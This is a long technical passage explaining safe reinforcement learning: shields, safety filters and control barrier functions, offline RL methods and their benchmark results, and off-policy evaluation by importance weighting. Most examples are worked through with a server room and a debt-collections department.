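*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a filter that plans ahead. In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot water tank and tries to save energy. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To reduce wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds.

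The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the agent opened it at 94 litres, up to 6 litres could flow in before the agent was allowed to close it again, which would fill the tank. A rule that only forbade opening the valve when the tank was already full would therefore come too late. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres while the valve is closed.

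A computer can work out these thresholds from two inputs. One is the set of rules, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen over time. The other is a coarse model of everything the tank might do. The calculation has four steps:

1. The program turns the rules and the model into a game. The environment chooses any flow that the model allows, and the system chooses a valve position. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
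2. The program removes every state that breaks a rule.
3. It then removes every state in which all available actions could lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. The finished shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is still in the game.

This took less than a second for the tank. The model contains no probabilities and no information about energy use, which the agent learns for itself. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement also works for an already trained policy.

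Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, a robot in a grid, a simulated car and an Atari game. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster. However, Krasowski and colleagues point out that the work of building such a shield grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method only suits small models.

### Correction to the nearest permitted action

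Cooling power can take any value within a range, so a filter cannot check every option in turn. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, designed a filter for physical systems of this kind, with data-centre cooling as one of their motivating examples. It predicts the next value of a measured quantity, *m*, such as the temperature:

$$m(s')\approx m(s)+g(s)\cdot a$$

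A neural network trained on past data estimates *g*(*s*), the effect of each unit of action. The filter then finds the action closest to the agent's proposal that keeps the prediction within the limit, *C*. If only one limit matters at a time, the answer is a short formula:

$$a^{*}=a-\lambda\,g(s),\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\;\frac{m(s)+g(s)\cdot a-C}{g(s)\cdot g(s)}\right)$$

Here λ is again a multiplier, but the filter calculates a new one for every action instead of adjusting it slowly over training.

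Suppose a server room is at 26°C and its limit is 27°C. The agent proposes to cut cooling power by 30 percentage points, and each point cut raises the temperature at the next step by 0.05°C. The predicted temperature is 27.5°C, so the filter reduces the cut to 20 points, which brings the prediction to 27°C. A proposed cut of 15 points would pass unchanged.

Dalal and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within boundaries. With the filter, the agent never broke a limit in any of ten training runs per task. Penalties for approaching a boundary did not prevent violations at any of the six distances they tried. But the filter's model came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and any boundary crossing in those episodes ended the episode early and was not counted in these results. The filter also had to start corrections some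 distance from the boundary, because a moving object cannot always stop in one step.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a systematic way to slow the approach to a limit. The designer first defines a safety margin, *h*, which is positive on the safe side of the limit and zero at the limit itself. For the server room, *h* is 27 minus the temperature. The filter then requires every action to satisfy

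$$h(s_{k+1})\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,h(s_k),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

The constant α is the largest share of the margin that the agent may use up in one step. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) shows that if the condition holds at every step, the margin after *k* steps is at least (1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup> times the original, so it cannot be negative if the original was not.

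At 26°C the margin is 1°C. With α at 0.2, the next margin must be at least 0.8°C, so the next temperature can be at most 26.2°C. The limits for the two steps after that are 26.36°C and about 26.49°C. The room can approach 27°C but never pass it. The filter would reduce the 30-point cut in cooling to 4 points. With α at 1, it would allow 20 points, as in the previous example.

Finding the nearest permitted action is easy for a linear temperature model. For other models, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that this is generally a nonconvex problem, for which solvers may fail to find the best answer.

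The condition applies to the real next temperature, but the filter only has a forecast. If the forecast can be wrong by up to 0.3°C, the filter has to subtract this from 26.2°C and permit only actions with a forecast of 25.9°C or less. The agent must then plan to cool the room by at least 0.1°C, even though the room is still 1°C below its limit. By the same calculation, the agent must plan to cool the room whenever it is above 25.5°C, so it has to give up the top 1.5°C of the range in normal operation.

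A filter that ignores forecast error can let the room overheat. If every forecast is 0.3°C too low, the temperature can rise from 26°C to 26.5°C, then 26.9°C, then 27.22°C. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a bound on this kind of overshoot. In this example, the bound is the forecast error divided by α.

| α | Highest next temperature from 26°C | Highest permitted forecast, allowing for error | Temperature the room can approach if the filter ignores errors |
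|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.1°C | 25.8°C | 30°C |
| 0.2 | 26.2°C | 25.9°C | 28.5°C |
| 0.5 | 26.5°C | 26.2°C | 27.6°C |
| 1 | 27°C | 26.7°C | 27.3°C |

A small α gives the worst result in the last column, even though it looks cautious. Once the room is above 27°C, the filter only requires the excess to shrink by a fraction α at each step, while a new error can add another 0.3°C.

In practice, someone has to estimate how large the error can be. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with data held back from training. This is sensible, but a heatwave or a new rack of servers could cause larger errors than any in those data.

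### What the guarantee needs

A filter can guarantee that a system stays within a limit only if four conditions hold:

- The filter has a correct model or a reliable bound on its errors. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the model can be much simpler than the real system, provided that it covers everything the system might do. If the outflow from the water tank could reach 2 litres per second, the shield's threshold of 4 litres would be too low.
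- The filter can observe the state. A sensor near the cold air supply may read 26°C while a server at the back of the room is at 29°C.
- A safe action always exists. On a hot day, the room might warm by 0.4°C even at full cooling, and then no action would keep it below 26.2°C at the next step. The designer has to rule out such situations or provide a fallback, such as shutting down some servers. One type of filter approves an action only if it can find a complete plan for reaching a state where the system can remain safe. If it later fails to find a new plan, it follows the rest of the old one.
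- The harm is predictable at the moment of choice. Dalal and colleagues rely on the fact that actions in their physical systems have fairly short-term consequences. They concede that the problem may be intractable when actions have long-term effects.

Many harms that matter to a business fail the last condition. A lender cannot block every loan that might end in default, just as the collections department could not ban all complaints. It could block loans with a predicted default risk above 10%, but this limits the predicted risk of each loan, not the number of defaults. The lender would still expect 400 defaults from 10,000 loans that each have a 4% chance of default, and a recession could make all the predictions too low at once.

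Lost customers are a similar problem. A customer may leave after several small price rises, none of which would have been enough alone, and the company may not notice for months. A filter can cap each rise, or the total over a year, but there is no clear limit beyond which the customer leaves.

A run-time filter usually checks one case at a time, so it can miss unfairness that appears only across many cases. When the collections agent levied everyone in one district and nobody elsewhere, each levy could have passed every rule about individual debtors. The department could add a running count to the state and block further levies once it had levied a quarter of the debtors in the district. It can cap levies this way because it controls them, but it can't cap complaints, which arrive too late to block the levies that caused them. A cap can also create a new unfairness, because whether a debtor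 faces a levy may depend on whose case comes up first.

### Violations and returns in tests

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how a filter affects both safety and reward. A simulated car had to either reach a goal without hitting pillars or walls, or drive fast around a circle without crossing a wall. They trained agents with two filters and compared them with CPO and a standard unfiltered agent, running each method five times.

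One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and let the action through only if the car could still reach a safe state, such as a complete stop. It had no violations in either task. The other used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. It had fewer violations than CPO or the standard agent, but still had some because the network made errors. The first filter relied on an accurate simulator and on the car being safe once it stopped. Few businesses have a comparable simulator and safe state for their customers.

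Neither filter reduced the final return. In the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter achieved a significantly higher return than the others. The researchers also proved that an agent with a perfect filter performs as well in the long run as the best policy that never breaks the limit. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain. Every safe policy therefore remains available, and the agent can learn the best one as in any ordinary decision problem.

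This result has two limits. First, a real filter with an error margin also blocks some safe actions, as the server room example shows, and the best safe policy may need them. Second, the theorem doesn't compare the agent with one that is free to do harm. In the car tasks, the standard agent's episode ended when it broke a limit, so it also had an incentive to avoid unsafe actions. In the collections department, by contrast, a filter that blocked all levies would cost $15 per case compared with the best policy under the department's 3% average limit.

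### Training with the filter or adding it later

An organisation can add a filter to a finished policy, which is useful if it bought the policy or cannot retrain it. But the policy may keep choosing actions that the filter rejects. The filter would constantly correct an agent that learned to run the server room at 26.9°C, and the agent's Q-values would describe actions that never take place. In earlier studies cited by Oh and colleagues, such repeated overrides made a system swing back and forth.

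Training with the filter lets the agent learn what happens after the filter corrects an action. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Training with the filter is usually the better choice if a suitable simulator is available.

The agent then has to decide how to learn from a corrected action. If it proposes a 30-point cut in cooling and the filter allows 20, it could credit the result to either number. Krasowski and colleagues compared several options on a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms. Crediting the proposed action but subtracting a penalty whenever the filter intervened gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid tasks, however, the robot found the best route only without a penalty, so the choice needs testing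 on each task.

An agent that isn't penalized for proposing unsafe actions may have no reason to stop, because the filter always replaces them with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy will stop proposing unsafe actions. The filter therefore has to stay on after training.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid robot with a filter and an extra reward for safe behaviour, then removes the filter before deployment because the robot has limited computing power and noisy sensors. The paper reports that the robot could still avoid obstacles and climb stairs. But removing the filter removes the check on each action, and a department that decides about debtors a few times a minute has plenty of time to run that check.

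Whichever approach it chooses, the organisation should record both the proposed action and the action the agent carried out. Frequent overrides suggest that the policy and the filter are poorly matched. The organisation should also log the final action's probability after filtering, because an analyst who has only the proposals would attribute outcomes to actions the agent never took.

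## How does an agent learn from past decisions without acting?

An agent can compute Q-values from a log with fitted Q-iteration, which Ernst and colleagues described in 2005 as a series of prediction problems. But this method also uses estimates for actions that the log may not contain, and most later offline algorithms try to limit the errors those estimates cause.

### Fitted Q-iteration

The agent starts with a Q-value of zero for every action and then repeats two steps:

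1. For each record *i* in the log, it calculates a target from the recorded reward and its current Q-values, *Q*<sub>k</sub>:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q_k(s'_i,a')$$

2. It fits a new function, *Q*<sub>k+1</sub>, that predicts these targets from the recorded states and actions with the smallest total squared error.

In the earlier example, a call brings in $100 and keeps the debtor in contact, which is worth another $80 next month, while a levy brings in $160 and closes the account. In the first round, the targets are just the rewards, so the agent values the call at $100 and the levy at $160. It also learns that a second call to a debtor who is in contact brings in $80. In the second round, the target for the first call includes the discounted $80 and rises to $172, while the levy stays at $160. The agent now prefers the call, although the log has not changed. Cases that last twelve months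 need twelve rounds.

The calculation goes wrong when the maximum in the target includes an action that nobody took in that state. Suppose the clerks never levied a debtor who was already in contact. The fitted function still gives such a levy a value, probably about $160, because other levies brought in that much. The target for the first call then becomes 100 + 0.9 × 160, or $244. If the levy would really bring in only $40, because the debtor has just paid, the call is still worth $172. The agent has overvalued the call by $72, even though the log contains plenty of calls. Each further round can carry this extrapolation error back to earlier decisions.

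### Why the errors add up

Random errors in an agent's estimates don't cancel out when it picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose the department can make ten different settlement offers, each truly worth $100, and the agent's estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $20. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest estimate averages about $131, even though the offer the agent picks is worth $100.

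The next round builds on that mistake. Suppose each offer brings in $10 now and leads to the same choice a month later, so its true value is 10 + 0.9 × 100, or $100. If the agent overvalues each offer by *b* on average, the next round of targets is too high by 0.9 × (*b* + 30.8). Starting from zero, the bias grows to $28, $53 and $75 in the first three rounds, and levels off at

$$b=\frac{0.9\times 30.8}{1-0.9}\approx 277$$

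The agent ends up valuing a $100 offer at about $377. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bias would exceed $3,000.

An offline agent cannot correct this bias by making the overvalued offer and seeing what it collects. A larger log reduces the bias only for the offers it contains. Four times as many records of each offer would halve the errors and therefore the bias.

### Staying close to logged actions

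The most direct remedy is to restrict the agent to familiar actions. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced in 2019, learns which actions the logging policy was likely to take in each state and considers only actions close to those. A version for debt collection might ignore any action that the clerks chose in fewer than 5% of similar cases. It would then exclude the levy on a debtor who is in contact, and the estimated value of the first call would return to $172.

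The threshold is hard to set. A strict one leaves only the clerks' usual action, so the agent can do little except imitate them, while a loose one allows actions with only a handful of records, whose estimates are the least reliable.

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, uses a penalty instead of a threshold. It adds a term for imitation, also known as behaviour cloning (BC), to an existing online algorithm called TD3. *Expert or not?* (2025) gives its objective as

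$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\right]$$

Here *D* is the log, *a* is the logged action and π(*s*) is the agent's own choice. λ is a fixed weight that an engineer chooses, unlike the multipliers used for limits on harm. Suppose the clerks forgave 20% of the debt in one kind of case, and the estimated Q-value rises by $2 for each additional percentage point forgiven. The best choice is then 20 + λ percent. With λ at 4, the agent forgives 24%. With λ at 40, it forgives 60%, which is far from anything in the log, so whether the choice is good depends entirely on the estimate being right.

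The penalty depends only on how far the agent moves from a logged action, so it keeps the agent as close to the clerks' mistakes as to their best work. When clerks made different choices, the penalty can also favor an action none of them took. If half forgave 10% and half forgave 50%, for example, the average squared distance is smallest at 30%.

### Lowering doubtful values

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues in 2020, lets the agent consider every action but lowers the values of those that are rare in the log. This is a form of pessimism, an idea that also has theoretical support under certain conditions on coverage. A simple version of the objective is

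$$\min_{Q}\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

The first term is the usual fitting error. The second lowers the values of actions drawn from a comparison policy, μ, and raises the values of the actions in the log. If the agent stores a separate value for each state and action, the solution is

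$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where β is the share of records in that state that contain the action. Suppose the clerks levied 10% of debtors and called the rest, and μ picks each action half the time. The formula lowers the value of a levy by 4α and raises that of a call by 0.44α. With α at $5, the levy falls from $160 to $140 and the call rises to about $102, so the agent still prefers the levy. Once α is above $13.50, the agent prefers the call.

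The α that protects the department from a badly estimated levy also stops it from using a good one. The penalty in this example depends on the share of levies relative to μ, so it would be the same with 10 levies in 100 records as with 100,000 in a million, even though the larger log leaves hardly any doubt about what a levy brings in.

Another pessimistic approach trains several Q-functions on the same log and uses the lowest of their estimates, which tend to be similar where there is a lot of data and differ elsewhere. The basic version, SAC-N, can need a very large set of networks, and *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) lists a range of 5 to 200. An and colleagues (2021) introduced SAC-N along with EDAC, which adds a penalty to keep the networks from becoming too similar. Even so, networks trained on the same records can still share the same mistake.

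### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never needs a value for an unrecorded action. It replaces the maximum in the target with *V*(*s*′), an estimate of what the better logged actions in the next state are worth. The agent learns *V* by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\right],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\kappa & \text{if } Q(s,a)>V(s)\\ 1-\kappa & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

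With κ at 0.5, *V* is the average value of the logged actions. A higher κ gives more weight to actions that are better than *V*, which pulls *V* towards the best of them. If clerks call 90% of debtors, which is worth $100 per debtor, and levy the other 10%, which is worth $160 per debtor, *V* is $106 when κ is 0.5, $130 when it is 0.9 and $155 when it is 0.99.

The agent then imitates the log but weights each action by exp(η(*Q* − *V*)), so it copies good decisions more often. With *V* at $130 and η at 0.05 per dollar, the share of levies rises from 10% to 69%. Setting η to zero gives plain imitation, and the share stays at 10%.

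With this way of choosing actions, IQL can change how often the agent takes each logged action, but it is not designed to discover better actions outside the log. If every clerk made poor offers, the agent learns to make the least poor of them. The bias from the settlement example can also return when κ is close to 1, because *V* then depends mostly on the few actions with the highest estimates, which may be high because of luck.

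### Learning a model from the log

An agent can also use the log to build its own simulator. It trains a model to predict the reward and the next state, then practises on the model's predictions. But it may find actions that work in the simulator only because the model is wrong.

MOPO, introduced by Yu, Thomas and colleagues in 2020, trains several models and lowers the reward where they disagree. In the form that Jackson and colleagues use, the reward becomes

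$$\tilde r(s,a)=\bar r(s,a)-\eta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where *r̄* is the average predicted reward and σ is the standard deviation of the models' predictions about how the state will change. Suppose the models predict that a levy on a debtor who rents will bring in $160, but their predictions of next month's balance have a standard deviation of $50. With η at 2, the agent counts the levy as worth $60. MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, also appeared in 2020. It builds a similar simulator but ends a simulated case as soon as the models disagree too much.

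Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal every error. If the clerks levied only debtors with steady wages, all the models may make the same wrong prediction for debtors without steady wages. Errors also build up when each prediction starts from the last one. According to Jackson and colleagues, MOPO worked best with simulated runs of only 5 to 10 steps, compared with 1,000 in a real run. MOReL could use runs about half the real length, but only after extensive tuning. Earlier tests of these methods also gave the agent the true rule for when a run ends, which a department with only a log would not have.

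### Asking for a high return

Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not use Q-values. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next action from the recent states and actions and the total reward still to come. During training, that total comes from the log. When the agent is deployed, an engineer sets a target total, and the agent subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the department sets a target of $300 and collects $100 in the first month, the target for the second month is $200.

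This approach does not distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose a settlement reliably brings in $120, while a court case brings in $300 one time in five and nothing otherwise, for an average of $60. Every $300 in the log came from a court case, so an agent that is asked for $300 will go to court and collect, on average, half of what settlements would have raised. If nobody knows what return is achievable, the return to ask for also becomes another setting to tune.

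### When offline learning can beat imitation

Without the Q-value, the objective of TD3+BC reduces to imitation, which means predicting what the logging policy would have done. This makes imitation the natural comparison. It needs no rewards and avoids the bias that comes from maximizing over estimated values, and it produces a good policy if the clerks made good decisions.

If all the clerks followed the same fixed rule, the log contains only one action per state, so there is no evidence in it that another action would be better. An offline agent can learn more when the clerks' decisions vary. For example, clerks who levy a random 10% of debtors collect $106 per case, and an agent that copies them collects the same amount. An offline agent can learn from the same records that a levy brings in $160, but if money is its only objective, it will choose the levy despite the 9% complaint rate.

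An agent can get part of the gain from a varied log without Q-values. If clerks sometimes pick the wrong action by accident, an agent that always takes their most common action does better than they did. Imitating only the cases with the highest returns is another simple improvement, but the agent can end up copying actions that succeeded by luck, as Decision Transformer can.

The more interesting possibility is to combine parts of different records, which *Expert or not?* describes as a way for offline algorithms to cope with logs of mixed quality. Consider two old cases:

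| | First month | Second month | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Friendly letter, $50 | Levy, $20 | $68 |
| Case B | Stern letter, $10 | Payment plan, $150 | $145 |

Both debtors were in contact with the department by the second month. An agent that imitates the better case sends a stern letter and then agrees a payment plan, for a value of $145. Fitted Q-iteration assigns a debtor in contact $150, the value of the better of the two second steps, so it values the friendly letter at 50 + 0.9 × 150, or $185. No clerk ever tried the resulting sequence, a friendly letter followed by a payment plan, but both actions are in the log.

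This works only if the two debtors were in the same state. Perhaps only people who had money responded to the stern letter, and the payment plan would raise much less after a friendly letter. If the state doesn't record this difference, the agent will expect to collect $185 but get less.

### Results on standard logs

For several years, most evidence on these methods came from D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots, mazes and other tasks that Fu, Kumar and colleagues released in 2020. A policy scores 0 if it does as well as random actions and 100 if it matches an expert. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) note in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* that most later studies left out two of D4RL's seven task groups, traffic control and driving.

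Jackson and colleagues rebuilt the main methods and trained each of them five times on D4RL's locomotion logs. These are the average scores for a simulated one-legged robot:

| Log | Imitation | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything a half-trained agent did while learning | 25.0 | 51.1 | 73.5 | 103.0 | 86.3 |
| Half-trained and expert behaviour together | 53.6 | 105.2 | 108.4 | 12.2 | 25.2 |
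| Expert behaviour only | 109.5 | 109.4 | 105.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

On the first log, which is the most varied, all four offline methods did far better than imitation. On the expert log, none of them beat imitation, and CQL and MOPO did barely better than random actions. Some of CQL's failures may be due to its settings, since earlier studies found that it is very sensitive to them. Even so, a department could not assume that the method that did best on the first log would be safe on the third.

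Company logs tend to be less varied than the first one. Qin, Zhang and colleagues argue in *NeoRL*, a benchmark published in 2022, that a working system rarely explores because doing so could cause damage, and that its log can also be small. If a power network's history is divided into weeks, it has only 52 records a year. Their benchmark therefore used cautious logging policies and between 100 and 10,000 records per log. Its 52 tasks included energy storage in buildings, stock trading and the distribution of discount coupons.

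Researchers trained BCQ, CQL, MOPO and three other offline methods. In 152 of 312 comparisons, the offline method failed to beat imitation, even though the researchers used live tests in the simulator to pick the best settings for each method. Only CQL was significantly better than imitation overall. When the researchers had to choose settings from the log alone, CQL lost this advantage and imitation had the best average rank of all the learned methods.

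The narrower logs seem to be part of the reason. On comparable robot tasks, the gain over the logging policy was smaller than on D4RL in 10 of 12 cases. For example, CQL gained 22.5 points for the one-legged robot, compared with 54.6 on D4RL. Increasing the same kind of data from 100 records to 1,000 improved five of the seven learned methods, including imitation, but increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 improved only three.

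Imitation has improved. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that imitation does about as well as many offline methods on D4RL if the policy can represent several distinct actions. Such a policy could offer either 10% or 50% forgiveness instead of averaging them to 30%. But Omi and colleagues tested one such method, Diffusion Policy, and found that it did well on many robot and maze logs and failed badly on others.

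### Long sequences of decisions

Offline learning has problems beyond gaps in the log. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested it with almost unlimited data. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and checked that the logs covered the necessary behaviour. The hardest task required a robot arm to move eight cubes into place. The others were two button puzzles and a large maze for a humanoid robot.

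None of the four standard methods tested, including imitation, IQL and a close relative of TD3+BC, solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. Using a network 35 times larger did not solve the problem. The same methods generally did well on versions with only two cubes or with fewer buttons, which suggests that they failed because the tasks required too many steps.

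A simpler experiment supports this explanation. An agent moved along a row of 256 to 4,096 positions. At each one it had to pick the correct one of two actions, and any mistake sent it back to the start. The log covered all positions and actions evenly. As the row got longer, an agent that learned from one-step targets, as in fitted Q-iteration, got worse faster than one that looked 64 steps ahead. Its Q-values were also much less accurate, especially at positions far from the goal. Yet both agents' Q-values fitted their own training targets about equally well, so a small training error is poor evidence that the Q-values are right.

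Looking several steps ahead helps because the agent uses recorded rewards for those steps and its own estimate only at the end:

$$y=r_0+\gamma\,r_1+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{n-1}+\gamma^{n}\max_{a'}Q(s_n,a')$$

In the example with ten settlement offers, a five-step target would reduce the bias from $277 to about $44. Park and colleagues found that longer targets improved results on many of their tasks. Their method, SHARSA, picks an intermediate goal several steps away and then imitates logged actions to reach it. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master all of them.

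The drawback of a multi-step target is that the agent judges its first action by what the logging policy did next. If the clerks usually followed a friendly letter with a badly timed levy, a two-step target makes the letter look bad. The agent can then no longer combine the letter from one case with the payment plan from another. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from short segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data.

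For a collections department that makes one decision a month, a year-long case has only 12 steps. A controller that adjusts a power network every five minutes makes 2,016 decisions a week, and may do better if it plans in longer intervals.

### How much live testing the results depend on

All these methods have settings to choose, such as λ, α, κ and η. In much of the research, researchers tried many settings in the simulator and reported the best result, so the choice of settings relied on live trials even though the agent trained offline.

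To measure how much this matters, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies with randomly chosen settings for each of ten methods on each of nine logs. They repeatedly drew eight of these policies and simulated an engineer who could test them one episode at a time before choosing one. No method was consistently best. ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC, came first on five logs for at least some number of test episodes, and IQL did so on four. MOPO, MOReL and a third model-based method did not beat imitation on any log outside locomotion, regardless of the number of test episodes.

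Trying more policies sometimes led the simulated engineer to choose a worse one. Some policies had a lower average score than others but a higher best score. As the engineer tried more policies once each, it became more likely that a policy of this kind would have a lucky episode and look like the best. This is the same problem as in the settlement example, with policies instead of offers.

Omi and colleagues trained more than 160,000 policies with ten methods on 114 logs. ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, ranked first overall on the robot and maze tasks. Plain imitation finished near the middle, and CQL came last. Many of the logs for these tasks came from trained agents or purpose-built planners, which probably favoured imitation. IQL had the highest average on logs from trained agents, and BCQ did best on those from scripted controllers. On Atari games,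 imitating only the best records came first and plain imitation second.

The choice of tasks also affects which method wins. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 logs from their 57 robot and maze logs, the overall winner failed to come first about a quarter of the time. Many published comparisons use about 10 logs, so a new method's first place in one of them is weak evidence that it will be best on another log.

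| Comparison | Live trials allowed for choosing settings |
|---|---|
| Many earlier studies, including on D4RL | Usually unstated, and in effect unlimited |
| Qin and colleagues, live selection | 1,000 episodes per trained policy, with three policies per setting |
| Qin and colleagues, selection from the log | None |
| Park and colleagues | Nine kinds of change to one method, judged by live success |
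| Jackson and colleagues | Results for each number of single-episode trials, shared among eight policies |
| Omi and colleagues | About 200 settings per method and log, with 100 episodes each |

Papers still differ in how they handle tuning. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports its results for different trial budgets, as Jackson and colleagues recommend. *ReFORM* (2026) uses the same settings for its own method throughout, but compares it with competing methods that their developers had tuned by hand for each task.

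The budget in the last row of the table is 20,000 episodes for one method on one log. In a simulator, these take only computing time. A collections department would have to test policies on 20,000 real debtors, and most of those policies would be worse than the one it finally keeps. Offline learning was supposed to avoid this kind of trial and error. Omi and colleagues found that 25 to 50 settings gave most of the improvement on robot and maze tasks, but at 100 episodes each, this still means 2,500 to 5,000 live cases. A department that cannot run that many trials has to choose its settings from past data, and in tests by Qin and colleagues, doing so removed the offline methods' advantage over imitation.

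## Can past data show how a new policy would perform?

An organisation that cannot try thousands of policies on live cases has to compare them using its log of past decisions. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The log only shows what happened after the actions the staff took. An analyst can give more weight to past decisions that the new policy would make more often than the staff did, or predict the outcomes of actions the staff didn't take. Both approaches are much more reliable for single decisions than for long sequences.

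### Reweighting past outcomes

Suppose the clerks levied a random 10% of debtors and called the other 90%. The department wants to know what it would collect if it did each half the time. With β for the logging policy and π for the new one, the new policy's expected reward in a state is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\sum_a \beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\,r(s,a)$$

The right-hand side multiplies and divides by β, which doesn't change the total. But it is now an average over the clerks' own actions, and the log contains those. The analyst therefore gives each record a weight, *w*, equal to the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity, and averages the weighted rewards:

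$$\hat J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

This method is called importance weighting, or inverse propensity scoring. Each levy gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each call gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. In a log of 900 calls that brought in $100 each and 100 levies that brought in $160 each, the weighted totals are $50,000 from calls and $80,000 from levies. Dividing their sum by the 1,000 cases gives the correct average of $130 per case. We can use the same weights to estimate harm. If the calls led to 9 complaints in total and the levies led to another 9, the weighted counts are 5 and 45, which gives a complaint rate of 5%.

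With correct propensities, the estimate is unbiased, but it is noisier than a live trial because 100 levies represent half of all decisions. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of live cases is to divide the number of records by the average squared weight. Here that average is 0.1 × 5² + 0.9 × 0.56², or about 2.78, so the 1,000 records provide roughly as much information as 360 live cases.

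Part of the noise comes from how many levies the log happens to contain. If the clerks had levied 120 of the 1,000 debtors by chance, the estimate would rise to $145. The weighted (or self-normalised) version of the method, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, would give $133. This version has a small bias. With a single record, for example, it returns that record's reward, whatever the new policy would have done. The bias shrinks as the log grows. Voloshin, Le and colleagues, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), found that the weighted version tends to be more accurate in practice.

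### Why the log needs chance and recorded propensities

If the clerks had followed a fixed rule, such as calling everyone who owed less than $5,000, the propensity of a levy on those debtors would be zero, and the data would contain no levy outcomes for them to reweight.

Many automated systems score every action and take the best one, so their logs contain no results for the other actions. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) describes such a system at a payments company. Adyen could use importance weighting only because the system chose actions at random for some of its traffic. A drawback is that random choices often differ from those of a good policy, which makes the weights large.

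Even if the old policy chose actions partly at random, the analyst needs to know the probabilities it used. The system should record them with each decision, because they depend on the model version, its inputs and the available actions, all of which may have changed by the time anyone evaluates a new policy. Rawat describes Horizon, a Facebook platform that stores the probability of the chosen action (its propensity) and the list of available actions with each decision. But *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) reports that many organisations cannot do this, for example because their decisions come from a mixture of learned models and fixed business rules.

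Analysts can instead estimate propensities from the log, but this assumes that the clerks used no information beyond the recorded state. If an analyst mistakenly puts the share of levies at 5% instead of 10%, each levy gets a weight of 10, and the estimate rises from $130 to $207. With the same error, the weighted version gives $141.

### Sequences of decisions

For a sequence of *T* decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

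$$w=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The analyst doesn't need to know how likely each state is to follow another, because these probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out. But the products vary enormously. Suppose each case involves ten monthly decisions, and the clerks levied 10% of the time while the new policy would levy half the time. More than a third of the logged cases consist of ten calls, and each of these has a weight of about 0.003, while a case with five calls and five levies has a weight of about 165.

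The average squared weight is 25/9 for one decision and (25/9)<sup>10</sup>, or about 27,350, for ten. A million logged ten-decision sequences therefore provide roughly as much information as 37 sequences collected under the new policy.

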